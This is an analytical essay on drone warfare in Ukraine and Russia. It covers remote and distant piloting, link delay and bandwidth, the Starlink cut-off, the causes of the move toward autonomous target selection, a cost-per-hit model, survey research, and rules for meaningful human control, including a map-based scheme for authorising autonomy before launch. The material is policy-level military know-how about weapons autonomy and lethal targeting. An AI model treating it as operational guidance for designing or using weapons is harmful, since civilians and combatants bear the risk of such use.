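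In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian pilots now down Shaheds thousands of kilometers away* (2026), Fedorov describes a deployed system that lets pilots control interceptor drones, which ram other drones in the air, from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Ukraine cleared a similar system for operational use in June, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves first NATO-standard drone control system* (2026). Interceptors raise fewer questions about human judgment because their targets rarely have people aboard, but they show that pilots can handle fast flying from a distance when software steers the final approach.

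### Delay and bandwidth

A distant controller sees the battlefield slightly late, and UNN (2026) calls this delay a key challenge of the method. Equipment and congested networks cause much more of the delay than distance does. Light in a glass fibre covers 1,000 kilometres in about five milliseconds. A Starlink satellite is roughly 550 kilometres up, so the trip to it and back to the ground adds about four more. The Ukrainian company DevDroid, which makes ground robots, told the broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026) that its delays are usually tens of milliseconds but can reach one or two seconds.

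An FPV drone at 60 kilometres an hour moves less than a metre in 50 milliseconds and 33 metres in two seconds. A pilot cannot dive accurately at a truck using video that is two seconds old. The same delay matters far less to a person who only has to approve a target from an image. Terminal guidance, which steers the drone through its final approach, therefore makes distant control more practical while leaving the decision to a person.

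Satellites in higher orbits make the delay longer. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, is nearly 36,000 kilometres up. Video relayed through it takes at least 0.24 seconds to get from the drone to the controller, and the command takes as long to get back, so the drone has moved eight metres before it responds.

Bandwidth is the other limit. DevDroid's software automatically lowers the video quality when delays grow, so that the operator can still react. This keeps the robot moving, but it can also blur a red cross or a pair of raised hands. An operator on a bad link can therefore remain in the loop but see too little to judge what the target is.

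### When Russia lost Starlink

Distant piloting also depends on whoever runs the satellites, as Russia found out in early 2026. It had smuggled in Starlink terminals and begun fitting them to drones, doing so on a large scale from January, according to the Institute for the Study of War. On 27 January, a Russian drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

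SpaceX and Ukraine responded within days. By 31 January they were blocking terminals that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour, which stopped fast drones but not terminals in trenches. On 5 February, according to DroneXL (2026), they disconnected every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list of registered users.

The Insider's *No connection* (2026) describes the results of the cut-off. Rubicon had been publishing videos of strikes 50 to 250 kilometres behind the Ukrainian front since late 2025, but it published none after the start of February. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that the Molniya drones attacking their supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared, which suggests that Rubicon had not just stopped posting videos. In the same weeks, Ukrainian troops retook more than 200 square kilometres by one estimate, and 49 on part of the front by a more cautious one. The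 cut-off probably helped, though Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area.

Russia's substitutes were poor. Its Yamal satellites are geostationary, and soldiers complained that the bulky dishes lost their connection when wind or snow shifted them. Ukrainian observers also began locating Russian command posts by spotting the dishes. Russian units chained radio links together too, but Ukrainian drones attacked the antennas. Some Russian units tried to bribe or blackmail Ukrainians into registering terminals for them. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026) points out that Russia could still control drones through mobile phone modems with stolen SIM cards, but these need a working phone network along the route.

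In May, three months after the cut-off, Russia began flying AI-guided Molniyas. The timing suggests that an army that loses the link to its drones has a stronger reason to let them choose targets than one whose controllers are only in danger. But Russia had already removed the modems from its V2U drones the previous autumn, so the timing isn't proof.

Ukraine depends on the same company even more heavily. The Insider counts about 200,000 Starlink terminals in the country, of which only a few thousand use SpaceX's more secure military service. It also cites Reuters' sources, who said Musk ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's Kherson offensive in 2022, and reports that technical failures disrupted operations in the summer of 2025. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukraine has responded by combining several satellite and ground links and accepting that connections will often be bad. This makes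 a total loss of control less likely, but Ukraine has no obvious replacement for Starlink when it needs live video over a road 200 kilometres behind Russian lines.

### One pilot, several bombers

Lasar's Group has launched bombers remotely since May 2022 and controls them over Starlink. Their targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, a flight of more than 25 minutes each way. A raid by five bombers used to need five pilots, who spent most of their time flying to the target and back. Mukhina reports that software now flies the route, and one pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike.

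If each attack takes four minutes, the single pilot spends 20 minutes on the raid, while five pilots flying by hand would spend about four and a half hours in total. The unit has fewer controllers to protect, and each strike still requires a person. But if all five bombers arrive together, the last has to circle for 16 minutes within reach of Russian air defences. Launching them four minutes apart solves this for fixed positions, which are most of the bombers' targets, but would not help with five trucks that appear at once.

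Other Ukrainian developers automate reconnaissance in a similar way. Sine Engineering sells modules that fly a small Mavic drone to an observation point and back, so the pilot only has to turn the camera. Its chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, estimates that 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy is for reconnaissance drones, which don't attack anything.

Keeping the pilot also costs less per drone for now. Chulyk estimates that an FPV drone that can find and destroy a target on its own as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, while a night-capable drone that a pilot flies and locks onto the target costs about $700. The autonomous drone would have to replace three to five piloted ones to be worth its price. His company argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten in hard missions. If so, piloted drones are more cost-effective except where jamming is worst.

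There is no public data on how many units let one pilot run several drones. Automation doesn't always reduce the number of people needed. Yevhen Lesin, an officer in a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people.

### Armed ground robots

Ground robots let soldiers hold or attack a position from shelter. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines and small crews increasingly hold the Ukrainian front line, with at most 12 fighters on five to ten kilometres in some sectors. Robots also carry supplies, lay mines and evacuate the wounded. Kostiuk and colleagues still considered them experimental in February 2026, mainly because the enemy can see them coming and the robots lose their connection over the last stretch.

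Robots are hard to keep connected because their antennas are so low. With the controller's antenna five metres up and the robot's at one metre, the curve of the earth limits the link to about 13 kilometres even over smooth ground, and craters and trees make it much shorter. DevDroid's control box therefore supports up to five types of link, including radio and internet. The company says operators can work from 500 or even 1,000 kilometres away, though it has tested control from abroad only on test ranges.

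A separate crew brings the robot forward and prepares it, then the operator takes over from a flat or house. At ten kilometres an hour, a robot needs three hours to cover 30 kilometres, and a whole mission can last seven or eight hours. Few people could concentrate that long in a dugout under attack, so distance probably improves the operator's judgment as well as their safety. When the link fails, DevDroid's robots drive themselves across short stretches until the operator resumes control, which a robot can do without being allowed to fire.

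Delay matters less when the robot moves slowly. In two seconds it travels less than six metres, and an operator who sees the picture lagging can slow it down. The same delay makes it much harder to aim a machine gun at a running soldier, so an armed robot is better suited to guarding a trench or path, where the operator can wait for a clear view, than to a fast assault.

### Where a protected human decision is practical

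The table judges each mission by whether a controller can stay out of the enemy's routine reach and still choose the target.

| Mission | How the controller can choose | Practical in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges, depots and other fixed targets | Before launch | Yes, at any range the drone can fly |
| Trucks 35–300 km behind the front | Satellite internet | Yes for Ukraine; very difficult for Russia since February |
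| Positions and equipment up to about 65 km from launch | Satellite-linked bombers, several to a pilot | Yes for Ukraine |
| Soldiers and vehicles within about 25 km of the crew | Fibre-optic cable | A person can choose, but usually from close to the front |
| The same short-range targets | Cheap satellite links on FPV drones | Only just beginning |
| Guarding a position with an armed robot | Radio or internet from a shelter or a city | In some places, where the link holds |
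| Moving targets beyond a dependable link | None that works reliably | No |

For Ukraine's middle-strike drones, the fourth premise is false. A Hornet's controller can already work as far from the front as somebody who launches an autonomous drone and goes home, and the launch crew faces much the same danger either way. Letting the Hornet choose which trucks to hit would help when Starlink fails, but it would add almost nothing to the controller's safety.

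The premise is partly true at short range. FPV crews do much of the killing, and most of them still work within reach of Russian drones. Fibre-optic control hides their signals and lets them choose the target, but it leaves them close to the front. If systems like the 425th Regiment's become common, these controllers could move to the rear, as the bomber pilots did. Until then, an autonomous FPV drone would protect its controller better than fibre can, because the controller could leave immediately after launch.

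The premise is strongest for an army without its own satellite network or a friendly provider. It can still hit fixed targets that a person has chosen, and it can use relays while they survive. To attack trucks 100 kilometres behind the front, it would have to keep a vulnerable link open or let the drone choose its own targets. Otherwise it would have to forgo the attack.

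## How much of the push to autonomy comes from attacks on controllers

An army that has lost its links to its drones has a reason to let them choose their own targets even if nobody attacks its controllers. The fifth premise is that armies at war choose what keeps their people alive and hits targets, and that their enemies follow. Attacks on controllers mainly affect the motive to keep people alive. An army could also adopt autonomous weapons just because they hit more targets.

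### Five causes

Besides danger to crews, armies have at least four reasons to adopt autonomy: jamming, a shortage of people, the speed of engagements, and cost. Each is a reason to automate something slightly different, so each should leave different evidence.

| Cause | What an army would automate | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to crews | Whatever gets people away from the front | Units that lose more crews adopt autonomy sooner, even where their links work well |
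| Jamming | Flight and target choice after the link fails | Adoption follows jamming from sector to sector, and is lower where crews have fibre-optic cable |
| Shortage of people | Work that occupies trained pilots, even pilots who are already safe | One pilot takes over several drones, and the army with more recruits automates less |
| Speed | Decisions that a person would make too late | Autonomy appears first in air defence |
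| Cost | Whatever lowers the price of a hit | Adoption rises when the computers get cheaper |

The most useful test would compare units that have the same drones and face the same jamming but differ in whether they face Rubicon. If the units facing Rubicon adopted target-selecting drones sooner, the danger to their crews would be the likely reason. Outsiders cannot make this comparison without published losses by role.

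Ukraine's move toward autonomy seems to have begun before the worst attacks on drone operators. Ukraine reportedly tested self-targeting quadcopters around mid-2024 and ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, and Rubicon began its systematic attacks on operators in February 2025. Russian forces had attacked drone crews since the start of the war, however, so danger may have played some part in both decisions.

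Individual cases suggest different causes for different kinds of automation. Orion moved its pilots to the rear because Russia was hunting them, and Lasar's Group gave one pilot five bombers because Ukraine is short of soldiers, but both kept human pilots. Russia has made the clearest moves to autonomous target selection, and the danger to controllers explains little of that. V2U controllers did not need to be near the front even before Russia removed the modems, and the AI-guided Molniyas came after the loss of Starlink. These are only a few cases, and Russia hasn't explained its reasons, but they suggest that attacks on crews mainly lead armies to move controllers to the rear, and that unreliable links are the stronger reason for letting software pick the target.

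Speed matters most in air defence. The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, because people could die during the wait for approval in a mass attack. However, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. The Octopus may be able to do more than the rules allow. But its targets are other drones, and a controller following a truck along a road usually has time for a one-second approval.

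The number of targets can also overwhelm the people who validate them. Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, or about one every 50 seconds. People still validate the targets, but an army that finds them at this rate will be tempted to skip the validation.

For now, cost discourages autonomous target selection on small drones. Ukraine allocated $2.8 billion in 2025 for attack drones that can cost as little as $400. That sum would buy seven million drones at that price, but only about 1.1 million at $2,500, the midpoint of Sine Engineering's estimated price range for a swarming drone that finds its own targets.

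### What Ukrainian leaders have said

Ukraine's government has linked autonomy to the attacks on crews. In a July 2025 interview with RBC-Ukraine, Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, described Rubicon's hunt for drone operators and said Ukraine's mission was "to enable remote operation as much as possible and eventually implement autonomy." His first goal was to let operators fly battlefield drones from any city in the country. Full autonomy would need a lot of research and investment, possibly for years, and the government was starting a grant programme for military AI.

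Rubicon's attacks on controllers are a much better explanation for distant piloting than for full autonomy. Distant piloting gets controllers away from the front, so an army that worried only about their safety could stop there. Full autonomy makes sense if the army also expects to lose its links to its drones, or to be short of pilots even when they are safe.

Other Ukrainian statements emphasise saving people and money. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone face Rubikon, Russia’s deadly new unit targeting drone operators* covers the same interview and adds an argument by Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief, that Ukraine can win only a high-tech war of survival fought with as few people and as little money as possible. That argument would hold even if Russia did not target drone crews.

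Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is severe. On becoming defence minister, Fedorov disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian front-line units have 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and some have as little as 30 percent. The danger and the shortage also make each other worse. Evacuating a wounded soldier now takes one to three days, so a soldier can lose a leg to a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat, and the army may lose a trained operator for good.

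Analysts such as Bondar and Corbett emphasize jamming more. But public statements are weak evidence of motive. A minister who wants money for drones would rather talk about saving soldiers than about desertion, and companies that sell guidance modules have a strong incentive to talk about jamming. Fedorov's statement deserves more weight than most because he named a specific enemy unit, a few months after most of its teams had moved to Donetsk.

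### What a hit costs

An invented example shows how the causes interact. Suppose an army compares its weapons by this formula:

cost per hit = (drone cost + chance of losing the crew × value of the crew) ÷ hit rate

The army values a crew at $500,000, which covers training, the hits it misses out on while a new crew learns the job, and the amount it would pay to prevent the crew's deaths. None of the numbers comes from a real army.

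| | Drone cost | Chance of losing the crew per launch | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio piloting | $500 | 0.2% | 30% | $5,000 |
| Autonomy | $900 | 0.05% | 20% | $5,750 |
| Radio piloting, danger doubled | $500 | 0.4% | 30% | $8,333 |
| Autonomy, danger doubled | $900 | 0.1% | 20% | $7,000 |
| Distant piloting, danger doubled | $900 | 0.1% | 30% | $4,667 |
| Distant piloting, danger doubled, with jamming | $900 | 0.1% | 15% | $9,333 |

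In the first row, each launch costs $500 for the drone plus $1,000 for the risk to the crew (0.2 percent of $500,000). At three hits in ten launches, that comes to $5,000 per hit. At this level of danger, autonomy costs more per hit because the drone is more expensive and misses more often. Autonomy becomes cheaper than radio piloting when the danger doubles, which fits the argument about attacks on controllers, though a 36 percent increase would be enough.

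A shortage of people has the same effect. If the danger stays at its original level but crews become twice as hard to replace, so that the army values each at $1 million, the costs are again $8,333 and $7,000. The formula multiplies danger by the value of a crew, so nobody can say how much of the change comes from each. By this accounting, an army with plenty of spare crews would have little reason to change its drones after losing a crew.

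Jamming can also make autonomous drones slightly cheaper to use than radio-piloted ones, even if the danger to operators doesn't increase. A drop in the radio-piloted drones' hit rate from 30 to 26 percent would be enough.

Adding distant piloting changes the result. A drone piloted from a distance costs as much as an autonomous one and carries the same risk, because soldiers have to launch both. Each launch therefore costs $1,400 either way, however many controllers the enemy kills elsewhere, and the two options differ only in their hit rate. With a 30 percent hit rate, distant piloting costs a third less per hit than autonomy. If jamming pushes that rate below 20 percent, autonomy is cheaper. In this example, the danger to controllers gives the army a reason to stop piloting from the front, but whether it should replace pilots with autonomy depends on jamming.

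The cost-per-hit calculation leaves out wrongful strikes. If the army counts every vehicle it destroys as a hit, destroying an ambulance lowers the average cost per hit. If the danger to crews has doubled and distant piloting is unavailable, autonomy costs $7,000 per hit and radio piloting costs $8,333. Autonomy then saves about $267 per launch. If autonomous drones make one more wrongful strike per hundred launches than piloted ones, that saving disappears once the army values preventing a wrongful strike at about $27,000, compared with the $500,000 at which it values a crew.

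### Why a rival might follow

McAuliffe describes Russia and Ukraine as racing toward fully autonomous drones and warns that the technology may outpace both countries' frameworks for human control. Such a race is usually explained as a prisoner's dilemma. If people make fewer mistakes than the software, both armies would prefer that a person approve every strike by either side. But if drones hit more targets without that approval, each army does better by dropping it, whatever the other does. Both end up with autonomous weapons, and neither gains an advantage.

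Secrecy adds to the pressure toward autonomy, because an army may adopt autonomous weapons out of fear that its enemy is about to. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to detect a software update, which could be enough to let some drones choose a target instead of only following one chosen for them. Ukraine learned from intercepted drones that Russia's newer V2Us had no communication equipment.

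The dilemma arises only if dropping human approval helps the army that does it. In the hypothetical example, an army with working links does better by piloting its drones from a distance than by making them autonomous, so it would gain nothing by copying an enemy that had switched to autonomy. Ukraine is closer to that position than Russia, which lost its best satellite link in February 2026. One side could therefore adopt autonomous target selection widely while the other used it much less.

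Autonomy in an enemy's drones does not by itself make a controller's job more dangerous. A Russian drone that finds its own targets is about as dangerous to a Ukrainian drone pilot in a dugout as one flown by a good pilot, unless it can hunt where Russian control links don't reach. Interceptors, nets and attacks on launch crews may be the best defence against both.

Competition pushes rival armies to adopt whatever works, including each other's methods, and autonomy is only one option. McAuliffe notes that Russia turned to Iran for help when it couldn't make enough one-way attack drones, and then built up its own production. Russia and Ukraine both now use large numbers of fibre-optic drones, which keep a person in control until impact.

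### Whether protecting soldiers changes people's minds

Voters or officers could object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons would save soldiers' lives. Researchers have studied this with survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of a story and then answer the same question.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz published an early survey experiment on autonomous weapons in 2016. Some of the Americans surveyed read that the weapons would protect US troops or were more effective than other weapons, and support was higher among them. Among those who read neither claim, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure, according to *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), a critique by the political scientist Charli Carpenter.

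Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only reasons to favour the weapons, and left out civilian deaths and malfunctions. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that Carpenter's survey had already shown opposition to the weapons, and that he wanted to see how far it depended on context. He acknowledged that his sample was not representative. Carpenter's earlier survey gives some support to the fifth premise. When she let people explain their views in their own words, the vast majority of those who favoured autonomous weapons wanted to protect their own side's forces, and few mentioned protecting civilians.

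Remote-controlled weapons can also protect soldiers, however, so a fairer test is whether people prefer autonomous weapons when both keep their own side equally safe. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, surveyed 999 Americans about a strike on a suspected insurgent camp in Nigeria. All respondents read that striking from afar would keep the troops safe, and then chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one.

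Only 7 percent of those who read nothing more chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled, implying about 13 percent, among people who read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. The odds rose another tenfold, implying roughly 60 percent, when the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to make that mistake. A larger difference had no significant further effect. Opposition to autonomous weapons can therefore weaken quickly if people believe they spare civilians. But the remote pilot in the story is safe, like a controller in Lviv, so the experiment cannot show how people would choose if the pilot were in a dugout near the front.

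The same researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about targeting mistakes affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

Soldiers' safety had little effect on support for strikes by ordinary armed drones in a European study. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, asked 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany to rate a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases from 1 to 7. An attack by paratroopers averaged 3.77 and a drone strike 4.00. Adding that the drones would put no military personnel at risk raised the average only to 4.06, while a reminder that drone strikes had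 often killed civilians reduced support by more than a point. Respondents probably already knew that a drone has no pilot aboard, so they learned little from the statement about safety, but even the total difference between paratroopers and drones was only about a quarter of a point.

McDonald and Walsh (2020) argue in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* that experiments may overstate how much public support a government gains from weapons that put none of its soldiers at risk. Governments choose weapons to suit the conflict, so people who read about a drone strike may also assume that the war is different.

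More recent surveys find that many people still distinguish autonomous killing from other military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The survey did not vary how many soldiers the weapons would save, so it measures the starting level of opposition and not how much saving soldiers would reduce it. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) argues that the stability of such attitudes depends on moral conviction and on whether people are concerned about the weapons themselves or about their results.

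Officers' views probably matter more in wartime, because officers decide how to use the weapons they receive. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They read about the US Army using a new AI technology in a war against an equally strong enemy, then rated their trust in the technology on a scale he converted to run from 0 to 1. He varied nine features, including the technology's autonomy, the civilians it killed and the soldiers it saved. His earlier account for the Modern War Institute, *Trust but Verify*, reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings. They were not a representative sample of the US military.

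Full autonomy reduced officers' trust in AI by 0.09 compared with technology that shared control with a person. Officers trusted AI more when it saved more soldiers, but civilian deaths mattered more to them, and the highest number of civilian deaths reduced trust by 0.31. Some officers weighed soldiers' lives directly against civilians', including one who was willing to accept civilian casualties if the technology "saves at least as many US soldiers."

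The result most relevant to the idea that enemies follow each other is that officers trusted the AI about equally whether China, Russia or an American ally had also adopted it. Lushenko contrasts this with Horowitz's 2016 study, which found that international competition could raise public support for autonomous weapons. The two findings are compatible, since an officer may think the army needs a weapon and still not trust it.

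Future officers may be less cautious. Nearly 500 American officer cadets took a version of the survey in November 2023. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

None of these researchers surveyed soldiers in Ukraine or Russia. A commander there who had just lost a drone crew might value his soldiers' safety much more than an officer at a war college in Pennsylvania would.

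## What meaningful human control requires, and whether it can be exercised before launch

A commander who has just lost a drone crew could order the next crew to leave as soon as it has launched a drone that finds its own targets. Whether a rule on human oversight should allow this depends on what human control is for, which lawyers, philosophers and governments have debated since 2013.

### The main accounts

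Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. It wanted such control over every individual attack. The group soon explained that pressing a fire button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not count as meaningful control. The phrase spread quickly in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, partly because governments could endorse it without agreeing on what it meant.

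"Individual attack" is also ambiguous, because in the law of war an attack can be one shot or an operation involving many. If a raid on a stretch of road counts as a single attack, a commander who authorises it in advance may have controlled it, even though nobody approved the strike on each truck.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave "meaningful human control" a more exact meaning in 2018. They borrowed from a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own capacity to respond to reasons. Their first condition, *tracking*, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, if the truck on the road turns out to have a red cross on its side, the drone must turn away, whether a controller or its software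 makes it do so.

Their second condition, *tracing*, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A commander who sends out a drone without knowing how often its software mistakes vans for military trucks does not meet this condition, even if regulations make him answerable.

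Neither condition requires a person to decide at the last moment, so the account allows for control before launch. It also implies that a person in the loop can lack control, for instance if the video is too blurred to show the red cross. But the account doesn't specify how many reasons a weapon must respond to. An artillery shell responds to none after it leaves the gun, yet few people would call it uncontrolled, because little can change in the minute or so before it lands. Much more can change while a drone searches a road for forty minutes.

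The International Committee of the Red Cross worries that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. In 2021 it called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, restricting the area, duration and scale of use, and keeping the weapons away from civilians. A commander can set all of these limits before launch. But the committee also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time, which is impossible without a communications link.

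The United States prefers the term "human judgment." Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, but the phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in practice, though in a disjointed form. He objects to talk of "loops" partly because it sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement.

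### American rules on a lost link

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that the directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. The directive requires extra review for most weapons that select their own targets. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

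The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking targets after losing communications unless an authorised operator had already selected those targets. A drone on terminal guidance could finish its dive at the truck its controller had locked onto, but it could not look for another.

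The 2023 version has no such clause. The change matters less than it might seem, because the old clause was one of the conditions for avoiding senior review. Under the old version, developers who wanted a drone to hunt for targets by itself when jammed could ask for senior approval. They still need that approval, because a weapon with an autonomous mode requires review even if it also has a semi-autonomous one.

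A more general rule now covers an autonomous drone that has lost its link. The drone must complete its attack within a period and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator, and without a link it can only break off. An approved drone may keep searching for targets after it loses its link, as long as it stays within those limits.

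The limit on area was new in 2023. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the policy, also notes that the testing requirement has softened. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons would work as intended, and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

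Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive lists jamming and degraded communications as possible causes of failure. Developers must reduce the risk that such failures lead to unintended attacks, but only to an acceptable level. The directive expressly rejects minimising risk by never attacking.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the yearly review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. Just Security, a law and policy site, still called it pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published it by early December. The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force.

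The memorandum does not require human approval of each strike. It calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. A drone without a communications link would not meet this standard if the Pentagon applied it to each drone in flight, but if the standard applied to the whole fleet, a unit could meet it by studying the previous day's strikes and correcting the software.

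A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would go further. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let an operator supervise them, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. Read strictly, these requirements would rule out drones that carry no radio. The same draft endorses autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to make full use of them.

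### What remains when the link or the controller is gone

A single weapon can have several points of control. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, describes CODE, an American programme for groups of drones that work together under one person's supervision. On a search-and-destroy mission, the operator draws a box around the search area, confirms each target the drones find, and authorises the attack. If the link fails after launch, the limit on the search area is the only one of these controls left.

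Losing the controller is a different problem from losing the link, because a transmitter can keep working after the person beside it has died.

| Where the person decides | What the person judges | If the link fails | If the controller dies but the link works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | This object, at this moment | No strike | No strike, unless somebody takes over |
| Supervision with a veto | Whether to stop an attack that software has begun | The drone carries on or breaks off, depending on its design | The drone carries on |
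| Pre-launch authorisation | A type of target, an area and a period | The drone carries on within its limits | The drone carries on within its limits |

Requiring a person to approve each strike is the safest rule for civilians when something goes wrong, because the drone cannot attack without approval. But an enemy can therefore stop the attack by killing the controller or jamming the link, which gives an army under pressure a reason to abandon the rule.

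A veto fails more dangerously. The usual safeguard is for the drone to break off when it stops receiving an automatic signal, but that signal shows only that the transmitter works. The drone could instead break off unless its controller confirms every minute or so that they are still watching, much as train drivers have long had to keep pressing a pedal or handle to show that they are alert. Each confirmation would give the enemy another transmission to trace, unless the controller worked by cable or from a distant city.

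Of the three arrangements, only pre-launch authorisation always allows the attack to continue, whether the army has lost the link or the controller. Any human judgment about the target has to be included in the instructions before launch.

### Carey's proposal

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes a way to exercise human judgment before launch. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he calls the requirement that a person approve every attack "effectively dead". Approval depends on a communications link, enough time and an operator with attention to spare, and he argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. "Dead" is too strong, because Ukrainian controllers still select trucks as targets using satellite internet, and Carey himself accepts that fibre-optic drones can keep a person in control. His more defensible claim is that an army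 can't make approval its main safeguard if the enemy can routinely prevent it.

His starting point is Aegis, the air-defence system on American warships. Its commander doesn't have to approve every interception. Aegis can engage more than 100 targets at once, and the commander chooses beforehand how much freedom it has against each kind of threat. Carey thinks this is insufficient for attack drones, because one flight may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground, and changing the settings on the way would require a link. He would therefore tie a drone's freedom to a map:

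1. Testers certify how reliably each type of drone can carry out each "program", meaning a set of target types, rules of attack and a level of autonomy.
2. The commander divides the area of operations into cells and grades each one by risk. The grade sets a ceiling on autonomy. In a cell without civilians or friendly forces, a suitably certified drone can pick its own targets. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating can, and a person has to control the others directly.
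3. Each grade applies for a limited time.
4. The crew load the map before launch. The drone then changes its program when it crosses a boundary or when the time runs out, using its own clock and navigation, so jamming the link does not disable the limits.
5. When the drone leaves a cell or the time expires, it falls back to its most restrictive program until somebody loads a new designation.
6. Every boundary has a recorded author, rating, time and expiry. If an attack goes wrong, investigators can ask whether the commander graded the cell correctly and whether the testers certified the drone honestly.

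On the road in the earlier example, the commander might allow strikes on military trucks along one two-kilometre stretch for forty minutes. A drone that followed a truck out of that stretch and into a village would have to abandon the attack.

Armies already restrict weapons in similar ways. They mark out "kill boxes", in which aircraft may attack for a set period, and no-fire areas around protected places. Carey adds autonomy to a system that staffs know how to use, and a person can make each decision in it without being rushed.

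Certification needs the map, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose testers find that a drone attacks 99 percent of the military trucks it sees and mistakenly attacks 1 percent of the civilian ones.

| Share of trucks that are military | Share of attacks that hit civilian trucks |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1 in 2 |

The drone performs equally well in every row, but using it is tolerable on the first road and disastrous on the last. Only someone who knows who uses a road can tell whether the drone is tolerable there.

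### What could go wrong with the map

A short window is little help if the scouts' information is old, because civilians move and the map isn't updated when they do. Suppose people return to an abandoned cell about once every ten hours on average. The chance that somebody has arrived t hours after the scouts last looked is then 1 − e^(−t/10). If a forty-minute window opens immediately after the scouts look, the chance reaches 6 percent by the end of the window. If it opens two hours after they look, the chance reaches 23 percent by the end. Six hours after a look, the chance is 45 percent.

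Carey accepts that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work". He expects AI to become better than people at grading cells in real time, and would let software draft the map as long as people decide. But a drone without a link can't receive the new map, and if there are many cells to approve, people may end up approving whatever the software produces. Ukraine's drone commander describes a kill zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. A brigade covering ten kilometres of front would have 250 one-kilometre cells on the enemy's side alone, and renewing them all hourly would mean a decision about every 14 seconds.

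A commander could avoid this by opening only a few cells and leaving the rest at the most restrictive setting, which is probably the best version of the scheme. Larger cells would also reduce the work, but they are more likely to contain both a supply road and a house.

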